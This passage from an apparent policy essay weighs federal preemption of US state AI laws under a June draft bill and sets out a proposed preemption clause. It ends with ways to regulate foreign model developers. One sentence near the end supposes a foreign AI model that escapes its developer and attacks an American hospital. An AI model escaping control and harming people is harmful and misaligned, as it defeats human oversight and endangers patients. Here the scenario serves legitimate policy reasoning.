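The June draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted generally applicable laws, such as a ban on fraud, and rules about activities after deployment. A year earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a broader measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws they considered onerous.

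The best practical argument for a single national rule is that a developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Texas. If each state could regulate training, the strictest state would in effect set the rule for the others, whose voters had no say in it. A single rule would also replace the different deadlines for reporting the same incident, which are 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

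Bullock also thinks AI may become a serious national security problem within ten years, and possibly within two. He argues that only the federal government could handle it and that the necessary expertise takes years to build. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards for safety frameworks, so officials could have rejected a framework as thin as xAI's.

A federal floor would set minimum duties and let states add to them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the June draft instead "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). States have so far acted faster than Congress, and some of the draft's transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53. States also provide a backup if federal officials lose interest. Bullock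 notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who would have overseen the draft's rules, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

The number of state laws the draft would have displaced depends on how courts read the word "specifically". Suppose a state requires companies that run chatbots for children to make sure the bots never encourage self-harm. The law names the operators, but only the developer can make the model reliable enough, by training it differently. A court would uphold the law if it looked only at the wording, but might strike it down as a regulation of development if it considered the law's effect.

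Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. On this reading, the draft would have displaced California's law on disclosing training data and much of a Texas law against systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have displaced many states' rules on children's chatbots. The Washington Examiner reports that Illinois's SB 315 would have survived. Bullock's view is more convincing, because the draft's definition of development includes testing a model before deployment and deciding whether it is safe enough, and both are central to what SB 315 regulates.

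He concludes that the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written. He most wants to protect the laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and voters more worried. He would accept federal transparency, incident and audit duties if they replaced only the matching state duties.

A preemption clause could combine that exchange with Khan's point about timing:

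> A state may not enforce a duty listed in this section against a frontier developer once the matching federal duty is in operation. If the federal duty expires or a court suspends it, the state may enforce its own duty again.

Under this clause, New York could enforce its 72-hour reporting rule until a federal office was ready to receive reports. Illinois could require audits until federal verifiers began work, and Texas would keep its law on abuse material because the list wouldn't mention it. Companies would have to follow both state and federal rules for a year or two. An administration might declare an understaffed office "in operation", so states should be able to challenge that decision in court.

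Bullock also objected that under the June draft, a developer could have hired an auditor, opened its records and then ignored the findings. Later federal bills address this by adding emergency suspensions, a power to block releases or binding safety standards. Narrow preemption is easier to defend if the federal government can stop a dangerous model, because states then lose less by giving up their own laws. That power doesn't justify displacing state laws on subjects the federal bill leaves out. The scope of preemption is still in dispute, since the Senate negotiators' September draft would reportedly override state AI laws too.

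### Reaching foreign developers

A national law that bound only domestic companies would not cover dangerous foreign models and would put local developers at a disadvantage. The EU deals with this by applying its AI Act to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, who keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers to the AI Office. Free open-weight models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

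American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. A federal law should therefore state that it covers every developer that offers a frontier model to people in the United States, and it should require foreign developers to name an American agent who can receive orders. States have less reach, and Bullock doubts that New York's financial regulator could supervise even Californian companies as closely as a federal department could.

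A government has leverage over a company that wants customers in its market. If a Chinese developer sold subscriptions to American businesses, U.S. officials could fine it and, if it refused to pay, order payment companies to stop processing its sales. Those officials would have little leverage over a developer that published its weights for free and had no American office, staff or bank account.

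The law could instead require American cloud companies to obtain an independent evaluation before offering such a model to thousands of customers. A cloud company could not explain how the developer trained the model or report what happened inside the developer's laboratory, so the evaluation would have to rely on tests of the finished model.

Governments can also refuse to buy AI systems that haven't passed a safety evaluation. OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognized one. Khan considers this one of the blueprint's more enforceable ideas, because the government controls its own purchases and needs no new legal power. She warns that if only a few large companies can get the evaluation, the rule will in effect restrict agencies to those incumbents. Small and foreign developers should therefore be able to apply for evaluation on the same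 terms as incumbents.

None of these measures covers a model that a foreign company builds and uses only in its own country, even if the model escapes and attacks an American hospital. Prosecutors could bring charges under computer crime law if they could prove criminal intent, but they would probably never get the defendants into court. Preventing such an attack would depend on the other country's rules. The June draft directed federal agencies to form alliances with friendly governments on AI research and technical standards. That could help align allies' rules, but an agreement on containing dangerous models would also need to include China.
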